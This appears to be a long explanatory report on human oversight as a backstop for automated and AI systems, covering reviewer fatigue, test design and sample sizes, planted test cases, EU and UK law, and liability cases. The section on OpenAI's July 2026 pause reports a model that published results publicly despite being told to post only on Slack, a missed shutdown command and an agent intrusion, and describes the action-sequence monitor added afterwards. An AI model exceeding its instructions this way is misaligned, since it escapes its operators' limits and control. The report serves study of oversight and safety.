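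Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If a developer treats a quick approval as a sign of good work, training may favour agents that produce confident, easy-to-skim summaries. Those summaries would encourage even quicker approvals, which would feed into the next round of training. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it is already happening.

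The drop from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's test supports the claim about fatigue within a session. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker because it comes mostly from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Anthropic's finding that more experienced users interrupt more often also suggests that not everyone gradually stops supervising.

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose make sense even if the damage is temporary. These include reviewing a completed unit of work as a whole, requiring explicit verification before consequential steps, taking breaks, and giving oversight to someone who does not benefit from approving the output. An employer can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge their performance.

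### OpenAI's pause in July 2026

Approving actions one at a time can also miss a harmful sequence of individually harmless steps. An agent that may issue refunds of up to €25 without approval could issue 300 refunds of €20 and pay out €6,000. A limit on total spending would catch that, but other harmful sequences are harder to describe in advance.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes this problem in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. Once, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it also published them on a public website for code. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work, which is why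 publishing belongs among the irreversible actions.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to keep following its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is crossing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect what happened and let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

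Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, but it timed out before it could run. That was luck, so I would not count it as evidence that the monitor misses only minor problems. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious breach of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It gave no figures for missed actions or false alarms, so outsiders cannot judge how good the monitor is.

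The pause worked because few people were using the model and OpenAI was watching it closely. A human backstop can also come much too late. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out an intrusion from 11 to 13 July. A monitor that pauses the session before alerting anyone reduces the harm from a slow human response, if the task has a clean place to stop.

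## Test whether the backstop works

Three things have to be true for a backstop to work, and anyone who relies on one needs a figure for each:

- The system detects trouble early enough for someone or something to act.
- The person responds in time and does the right thing.
- If the person does not respond, the automatic fallback brings the system to a safe state.

A tester has to turn each of these into a claim that a test could prove wrong. "Nurses can take over the pump" is too vague. "On an ordinary night shift, a nurse takes over correctly within three minutes of the alarm in at least 90 percent of cases" specifies the people, the conditions, the deadline and the success rate. The tester should write the claim down before the trials start, because otherwise a takeover after 3 minutes and 20 seconds may be counted as a success.

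### The chain from detection to fallback

Suppose, in this invented example, that a system detects 95 percent of problems and a person takes over in time in 90 percent of those cases. When nobody takes over in time, the fallback works 98 percent of the time. Nobody notices the problems the system misses.

Out of 10,000 troubles, the system misses 500 and detects 9,500. People take over in 8,550 of those, which leaves 950 for the fallback. It handles 931 and fails in 19. In total, 519 troubles go unhandled, or 5.19 percent. If *d*, *t* and *f* are the success rates of detection, takeover and fallback, then

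share unhandled = (1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *t*)(1 − *f*)

| Change to the arrangement | Share unhandled |
|---|---|
| None | 5.19% |
| Timely takeover rises from 90% to 99% | 5.02% |
| No automatic fallback | 14.5% |
| No person | 6.9% |
| Detection rises from 95% to 99% | 1.2% |
| The person also notices and handles one in five undetected troubles | 4.19% |

Missed detection accounts for 500 of the 519 failures, so even a person who always took over in time would prevent only 19 of them. A company that spends its whole budget on faster takeovers therefore neglects the main cause of failure. The person may be more useful as a second detector. Someone who notices a fifth of what the detector misses would prevent 100 failures, as the last row shows, but they would have to watch the system rather than wait on standby.

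The table slightly understates the person's value as a backstop because it counts every handled problem as equally good. A car that stops in a motorway lane counts the same as one whose driver continues to the next exit, although most people would much rather be in the second car.

The calculation also assumes that the fallback succeeds in 98 percent of the cases where nobody has taken over. A test on a random selection of detected troubles may also give 98 percent, but it doesn't show how often the fallback works when nobody has taken over. Suppose the person fails whenever the fallback would, perhaps because there is almost no time to act. Both then fail in 190 of the 9,500 detected cases. With the 500 undetected troubles, that makes 690 failures, or 6.9 percent, which is the same as with no person at all, even though the person still takes over in 90 percent of cases.

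Detection, too, can fail together with the other steps. In fog, for example, the driver can't be counted on to notice one in five of the camera's misses, because the driver may not see well either. Testers should therefore run some trials through the whole chain and record which steps fail together. They should also test the fallback in the situations where people failed to take over.

### What each test method can show

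| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | The detector and fallback respond to the chosen faults | How people respond, and faults nobody thought of |
| Simulator trials with unprepared participants | How quickly and how well such people respond to a realistic failure | Whether they would do the same after months without trouble |
| Unannounced drills | Whether the actual staff, phones and spare equipment work on an ordinary day | Failures too dangerous to stage |
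| Planted test cases | How often people catch known errors during normal work | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| Review of real takeovers | What people and systems did under real conditions | Trouble that nobody detected |

**Fault injection** means breaking something on purpose. An engineer might unplug a camera, delay its messages by a second or freeze its last picture. The frozen picture is the most revealing test, because it still looks like valid data. Engineers should introduce each fault where it would really arise, so that the test includes all its consequences. Boeing did not do this when it tested pilots' responses for the 737 MAX. Engineers should also break the detector and the fallback themselves, and run some tests with the driver's seat empty. A computer can simulate thousands of these trials overnight, but a few need real hardware because simulations can miss physical wear,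 such as rusted brakes.

Simulator trials are the safest way to test how people handle dangerous failures. The participants should be ordinary users, not the company's engineers, and they should not know that a failure is coming. Each person can be surprised only once, so only a participant's first takeover is good evidence of how unprepared people respond. A tester can let the system run normally for a long time before the fault and tell participants that the study is about comfort, as long as they learn the truth afterwards.

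Drills test the arrangements around the person. A city dispatcher could call a robotaxi company's emergency line at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon and time how long the company takes to move a particular car. In the triage example, the hospital could disconnect the model one evening and check whether the workstations open the manual form within 30 seconds and whether the queue stays within its limit. An extra nurse who knows about the drill should be on duty, with authority to end it if patients wait too long. The dates have to vary, because staff soon learn to expect a drill that always falls on the first Monday of the month.

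Reviews of real takeovers show how people respond when nothing is staged. The reviewer should work out whether the takeover was necessary, for instance by replaying the recorded data to see what the system would have done next. These reviews usually miss undetected trouble, the largest part of the problem in the chain above, because it rarely leaves a record unless somebody gets hurt. Reviewers should therefore also examine a random sample of uneventful trips or decisions.

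### Planted test cases at airports

Weapons and bombs are so rare in luggage that a security screener may never see one. At many airports, software therefore adds a stored picture of one to the X-ray image of a real bag, a method called threat image projection. After the screener decides, the software shows that the threat was fictional, so no passenger gets into trouble. The airport records the hit rate, the share of planted threats that the screener finds. EU rules require many screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

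The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its principles to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Planted cases can reveal changes that nobody would otherwise notice. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, describes a study of checkpoint screeners whose hit rate fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. That is sooner than the half hour Bainbridge gave for quiet monitoring tasks. The initial drop was only 2 percent, but the decline accelerated as the shift went on.

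Measuring a single screener's performance reliably takes a lot of data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results over time and using a large library of threats that represent what screeners are supposed to find. Later research suggests using about 100 planted images per screener, provided they are hard enough. Even then, a screener who finds 80 out of 100 could have a true hit rate of about 71 to 87 percent.

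The pictures also have to look real. Screeners who rated a representative sample found visible flaws in 24 percent of the pictures and an unrealistic scenario in 26 percent. If people can recognise a planted image by its flaws, the hit rate measures how well they spot fakes. Planting threats also makes them more common, which helps people find them. That is a good reason to plant them, but the resulting hit rate is a poor guide to how well people would find threats if the planting stopped.

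Other workplaces can use the same method where a planted error can do no harm. A hospital can add an old scan with a known cancer to a radiologist's list. A company can insert a request to delete a database among an agent's approval prompts and discard the request even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic's study of approval prompts used a similar method. Planting a false obstacle in front of a driver on a public road would be dangerous, so that test belongs in a simulator.

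### How many trials are enough

Suppose a tester runs *n* trials and the backstop works every time. If its true reliability is *R*, the chance of such a perfect run is *Rⁿ*. To claim a reliability of at least *R* with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs enough trials to make that chance no greater than 5 percent:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*R*)

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a backstop works at least 99 percent of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. A backstop that works exactly 99 percent of the time would pass all 299 only about once in 20 attempts. The same confidence requires 29 trials for 90 percent reliability, 59 for 95 percent, 149 for 98 percent and 2,995 for 99.9 percent. Dividing 3 by the highest acceptable failure rate gives nearly the same numbers and is easier to remember.

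Ten successful drills in a row therefore support a claim of only 74 percent reliability. If one trial fails, a tester who wants to claim 99 percent needs 473 trials in total. The tester has to set the number of trials in advance, because anyone who restarts after each failure will eventually get a clean run.

A good backstop can also fail the test. One that works 99.9 percent of the time has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 299 trials, so a company that wants to be confident of passing needs a backstop much more reliable than the one it claims to have.

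The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten takeovers by each of 30 drivers aren't 300 independent trials, because one slow driver may account for ten late responses. Running the same software on the same recorded fault 299 times may amount to one trial. An update that changes how the system behaves makes the old results less relevant.

Surprising 299 people in a simulator would be expensive, and nobody is likely to surprise 2,995. But engineers can run that many trials of an automatic fallback, so it makes sense to claim only modest reliability for the person and get the rest from parts that are cheap to test.

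### Checklists and experiments

Regulators who require human oversight have to decide what counts as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes. In a checklist approach, an auditor turns the legal requirements into items to tick, such as whether there is a stop button, whether somebody has told the overseer about automation bias, and whether the overseer has had adequate training. In an empirical approach, overseers monitor the system for a set time while a tester measures whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

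A checklist is quick and cheap, but a company can tick every item and still have oversight that doesn't work. For example, a system may have a stop button that nobody presses in time. The item about automation bias is especially weak. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU law requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but the survey of developers by Wu and colleagues suggests that being aware of the bias doesn't mean a person will resist it.

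Experiments can measure whether the backstop works, but they take time, money and people who know how to run them. Langer and colleagues add that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. Some requirements also have no clear right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. But they warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it did the best it could.

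Existing research isn't yet enough to show that a company's own staff will work as a backstop. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies, which mostly use artificial checking tasks and measure success indirectly.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money but miss arrangements that clearly pass the checklist and then fail in use. The need for an experiment should depend instead on how much the safety case relies on the person. If the designer claims that a person will prevent nine out of ten injuries, somebody should test that claim even if the arrangement passes every item on the checklist.

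Checklists are still useful for finding obvious faults, such as a missing stop button, without an experiment. Writing down who does what can also help. When Gaube and colleagues used their template to document oversight of a hiring system, they found that two people shared the role of overseer and that each might leave the responsibility to the other.

A follow-up, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, lists when to update the tests among the main difficulties. One workable answer is to repeat each test after any change that could invalidate it. Fault injection is mostly automatic, so engineers can repeat it for every software release. Trials with people need repeating when the alarm, the time budget or the kind of staff changes. Planted cases can run all the time.

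#### The draft standards of 2026

Langer and colleagues expected new standards to guide compliance testing, and two have since appeared as public drafts. ISO/IEC 42105, which gives international guidance on human oversight, was open for comment until February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). The European draft, prEN 18229-3, is intended to support the EU's AI Act. DIN published the German edition of that draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, with comments due by 7 October.

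The European draft has clauses that a simple checklist would leave out, on the time available to react, overload, and cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. It also separates awareness of automation bias from testing for it, which is the most important distinction here. But the clause on testing is less than a page long. It is the only one in the contents with "testing" in its title, and no title refers to measuring whether people intervene correctly and in time. A company that wants evidence for the whole chain will probably still have to design much of the test itself.

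### Measures to track in use

Tests before release can't show how the backstop will perform after a year of routine, so the operator has to keep measuring. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report proposals from a research seminar that include performance with and without oversight, time to resolution, and the overseers' knowledge and workload. For a backstop, the most useful measures are probably these:

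- the share of known troubles that the system detected, broken down by cause, and the number of false alarms per hour
- the time within which 95 or 99 percent of people responded correctly, and the share of requests that ran out of time
- the share of takeovers that made things worse
- the share of unanswered requests after which the system reached a safe state
- the hit rate on planted cases, and how well people do the work without the system
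- the number of requests per person at the busiest time

Two popular measures can mislead badly. One is the number of disengagements, or times when an automated car's system switches off or its driver takes over. For years, California required companies testing such cars to report this number, and people often used it to rank the companies. But a company can improve its number by choosing easier roads or by telling its drivers to wait two seconds longer before they step in, and the longer wait makes the tests more dangerous. The count is still useful for calculating other rates, such as collisions per takeover.

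The other is the share of outputs that people override. A low share may mean that the system is rarely wrong, or that the person accepts nearly everything. Suppose two hospitals each review 10,000 outputs from a diagnostic tool. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Good tool, attentive reviewer | Poor tool, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 1,400 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 90 | 140 |
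| Right outputs overridden | 50 | 0 |
| Share of all outputs overridden | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 10 | 1,260 |

Both hospitals would report the same override rate, although one lets through 126 times as many errors. Setting a target for overrides would make this worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct outputs.

Planted errors can separate the two cases. If reviewers catch a share *h* of the planted errors, the number of real errors they miss is roughly

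missed errors = correct overrides × (1 − *h*) / *h*

The attentive reviewer catches 90 percent of the planted errors, so 90 correct overrides imply that 10 real errors were missed. The inattentive reviewer catches 10 percent, so 140 correct overrides imply 1,260 missed errors. These estimates are accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the hospital will underestimate how many real errors get through.

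A hospital can check the estimate by having a specialist judge the cases behind a random sample of accepted outputs without seeing the tool's answers. By the sample-size rule, if all 299 outputs in a sample are right, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 accepted outputs is wrong. In the hospital with the inattentive reviewer, about one in eight would be wrong, and the specialist would probably find the first error within a morning.

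## Assign legal duties and responsibility

If an inattentive reviewer misses an AI tool's error and a patient is harmed, the blame could fall on the company that made the tool, the hospital that used it, or the reviewer. The EU's AI Act divides duties between the company and the hospital. A British law on automated vehicles protects the person who may have to take over, but only until the time to respond to a takeover request runs out.

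### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's most detailed safety rules apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or parts of products, that already fall under EU safety law. Others have sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

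- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last item rules out a button that merely cuts the power when doing so would be dangerous. Some systems cannot halt safely, such as the hypothetical intensive care pump that has to keep delivering its drug. The list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the pump's maker could presumably argue that keeping the dose steady and calling a nurse is the right equivalent.

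The list covers what people are able to do. Article 14 sets no response time or minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police and border uses.

Under Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the example of a system that can safely interrupt its own operation when it detects certain anomalies or operates outside "certain predetermined boundaries" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 75*).

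Both passages make the automatic failsafe optional. The Act is therefore firmer about human intervention than about automatic shutdown, which is the wrong priority for any failure that develops faster than a person can react. A provider whose system can fail that quickly would still struggle to show that it is robust without an automatic fallback. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 and note that researchers had paid these rules little attention.

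### Provider and deployer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight measures | Builds them in where technically feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out | Follows the instructions and carries out those measures |
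| People | Makes it possible for them to understand, override and stop the system | Chooses, trains, authorises and supports them |
| When something goes wrong | Designs the system to withstand errors and faults | Suspends use if the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and informs the provider or distributor and the authorities |
| Records | Designs the system to log events automatically | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |

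A provider may rely on built-in measures, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. It could therefore assign the deployer a task that the deployer cannot perform. Suppose the maker of a triage model tells hospitals to have a nurse check every score, and each check takes two minutes. At 40 arrivals an hour, the checks would take 80 minutes of work per hour, which a single nurse cannot do, however well trained. The Act requires such measures to be appropriate for the deployer to implement, so the provider should state the workload it has assumed, and the hospital should compare that with its busiest evening before buying the model.

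None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems on the list of sensitive uses
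- **2 August 2028** for AI in products under EU safety law

The first date would probably apply to a new triage model, because the list includes emergency patient triage. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists August 2030 as the deadline for older systems intended for public authorities. Cars and aircraft are mostly covered by their own approval rules instead of the Act, and the rules for cars will include the UN framework adopted in June 2026.

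### The British user-in-charge

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a role called the user-in-charge, for someone in an authorised automated vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because the system is driving. This person is on standby, as at SAE level 3. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that the user-in-charge must be awake, in the driving seat, licensed and sober, but need not watch the road. They may not use a phone, but they may use the car's own screen, which switches off when the car asks them to take over.

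Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects this person from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. It does not cover unpaid tolls, a car they have left badly parked, or a feature they have tampered with so that it works where it shouldn't.

When a car issues a takeover request, its user becomes legally responsible for the driving again once the time allowed (for example, 15 seconds) runs out, whether or not they have taken the wheel.

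| What happens | Is the user-in-charge protected? |
|---|---|
| After 8 seconds the car, still driving itself, runs a red light | Yes |
| The person takes over after 10 seconds and at once hits a van that the system had steered towards | Yes, if a careful and competent driver could not have avoided it |
| After 20 seconds nobody has taken over, and the car stops as its authorisation requires, but in a place where stopping is an offence | Probably not |
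| After 20 seconds nobody has taken over, and the car swerves into the next lane instead of dealing safely with the lack of response | Probably, because the car has breached its own requirements |

This is fairer than making the driver responsible as soon as the alarm sounds, but much depends on the time allowed. The Act requires enough time for the person to prepare and take control, but doesn't specify a number of seconds. The Department for Transport has asked whether to set a minimum, like the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator experiment took nearly 26 seconds to take control. Under a 10-second limit, that driver would have been responsible for the car for about 16 seconds before controlling it, although the car would still have had to cope safely.

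A person claiming the protection must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no takeover request had expired. The best evidence is the data the car recorded. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to that data as still among the main unsettled issues for insurers, and an accused driver would need the data at least as much as an insurer.

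For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act makes a licensed company responsible for detecting and responding to problems. It also provides for independent inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame.

Most of this has yet to take effect. An official copy of the Act from August 2024 marks the sections on the user-in-charge as not yet in force, and nobody can be a user-in-charge until the government can authorise a vehicle. In June 2026 the government consulted on the safety principles for authorising vehicles, but the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* leaves handovers to the wider framework. Parliament still has to approve those principles, and the remaining consultation should come around the turn of the year, according to the industry association techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

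Uber and the British company Wayve have offered robotaxi rides in London since 3 September 2026, with a safety driver who must be ready to intervene. A 2018 law makes the insurer pay for accidents that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, without anyone having to prove negligence. The law firm Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) argues that this rule would appear not to apply to these rides, because the safety driver is monitoring the car. If that is right, an injured cyclist may have to prove negligence, and the safety driver is the obvious person to accuse.

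### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her cases is Air France 447, where public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes.

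She claims that the person nearest to a failure gets blamed for it, and that this person could not have done much about it. The Tempe case, in which an Uber test car killed a woman while its supervisor was watching a video, fits the first part of this claim well. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The supervisor was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

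The second part fits less well, because the supervisor would probably have had time to brake if she had been watching the road. The NTSB found that her inattention was the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and failure to supervise its operators as contributing factors. The criminal court could not spread responsibility this way because it had only one defendant.

#### The Benavides verdict

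A civil jury can divide fault by percentages, as one did in Miami in August 2025 over a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, a man driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo survived with injuries.

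Autopilot is a driver assistance system, so the driver was supposed to supervise it. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had two main defects, that Tesla had not restricted it to the roads it was designed for and that its checks on the driver's attention were too weak. They also called the name "Autopilot" misleading.

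The jury found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would bring the total it owes to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is a multiple of the full $129 million, in which case it would not reduce the award.

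The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In a supporting brief, the Washington Legal Foundation argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that the driver had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still open on 9 November, when Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported that Tesla was urging the court to throw out the whole verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness.

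The brief's argument about punitive damages is weaker than it looks, because a company can deserve punishment for its own conduct even if someone else contributed more to the crash. The split of fault matters more to Elish's claim than the punitive award does. The driver, as the nearest person, still took most of the blame, but his share was two-thirds rather than all of it. The jury faulted Tesla for failing to enforce operating limits and to keep the supervisor attentive, both of which are matters of design.

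Two well-known cases suggest that who gets blamed depends on the kind of proceeding and on who was hurt, though they cannot show how often the wrong party is blamed. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that a jury cleared Tesla in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash involving a driver who had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo, by contrast, had never agreed to rely on the system.

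To help prevent such misunderstandings, Britain will restrict marketing terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to authorised automated vehicles from 7 January 2027, with penalties of up to two years in prison, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). The restricted terms do not include "Autopilot", though the government may add to the list.

### Green's critique and the reply

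Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, objects to oversight rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they share two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the rules assume, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and correcting them without introducing new ones. Second, as a result, the rules make flawed systems look acceptable, so agencies adopt systems they should have rejected, and frontline workers carry the responsibility.

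Article 14 is open to this criticism. It directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which are likely to include those that are hardest to control. Anthropic's test of approval prompts also supports Green's first point, since most testers let a dangerous command through. But the point does not hold for every task, because airport screeners find many planted weapons even under time pressure.

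*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that for oversight to work, an overseer needs four things, which the AI Act covers unevenly.

| Condition | What to ask | Where the AI Act deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can the person change the outcome in time? | Override and stop in Article 14; authority in Article 26 |
| Access to the relevant facts | Does the person know what the system is doing and when it may be wrong? | Understanding, monitoring and interpretation in Article 14 |
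| Self-control | Can the person stay attentive and follow their own judgement at this workload? | Partly, through awareness of automation bias and the duty to support overseers |
| Fitting intentions | Does the person want to prevent harm, or mainly to clear the queue? | Not directly |

The conditions help assign responsibility. The Tempe supervisor had causal power, since she could have braked. She could see the road, but the car gave her almost no information about its own uncertainty. Her self-control and intentions failed, and Uber had made the failure of self-control more likely by leaving her alone with a monotonous task. A hospital that pays reviewers by the number of scans they clear would itself be undermining the fourth condition, the reviewers' intentions.

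The two positions are closer than they seem, because Green leaves open the possibility that oversight can work. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show empirical support for the proposed oversight before adopting the algorithm. A trial in which ordinary staff caught most planted errors at a normal workload should therefore count as support for that system's oversight, but a written policy or training certificate should not.

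Supporters of the four conditions would look for evidence of each one: a stop control that works in drills, staff who can explain the system's limits, records of workload, and pay that does not reward haste. Their account would be in doubt if people who met all four conditions still regularly failed to prevent harm. The definitions alone cannot rule that out, so supporters also need Green's kind of trial.

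The two approaches are most likely to differ when there is no evidence yet that human oversight works. An organisation that follows the conditions may improve the human's role and keep using the system. In Green's view, it should not justify using the system with oversight that nobody has shown to work. For a failsafe, Green's default is better, because an organisation that wrongly relies on a person may leave out the automatic fallback it needs.

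### What to document

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that when teams deploying AI are asked about human oversight, they tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the person on duty at 3 a.m. is allowed to switch the system off.

For the invented triage model, the hospital's record of who may take the whole department back to manual triage could look like this:

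| Question | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who may intervene? | The nurse in charge of each shift, or a named deputy during breaks | Signed rota |
| With what authority? | May switch the model off without asking anyone, and may call in two more nurses | Written order from the hospital's management |
| With what information? | Length of the queue, age of the vital signs, the model's response time and its known weaknesses | Screenshots, and results of a short test of each nurse |
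| In what time? | Within 2 minutes of an alarm, while no more than six patients are waiting | Response times from unannounced drills |
| What if nobody acts? | Workstations open the manual form by themselves after 30 seconds without a reply from the model | Results of fault injection |

The provider needs a matching record of the workload, skills and response time it assumed when it designed the oversight measures. If it assumed a reply within one minute and the hospital's nurses need two, both organisations can see the mismatch before anyone gets hurt. They should date their records, note the software version and keep the old records. After an accident, an investigator can compare what the nurse was supposed to be able to do that night with what the hospital had made possible.
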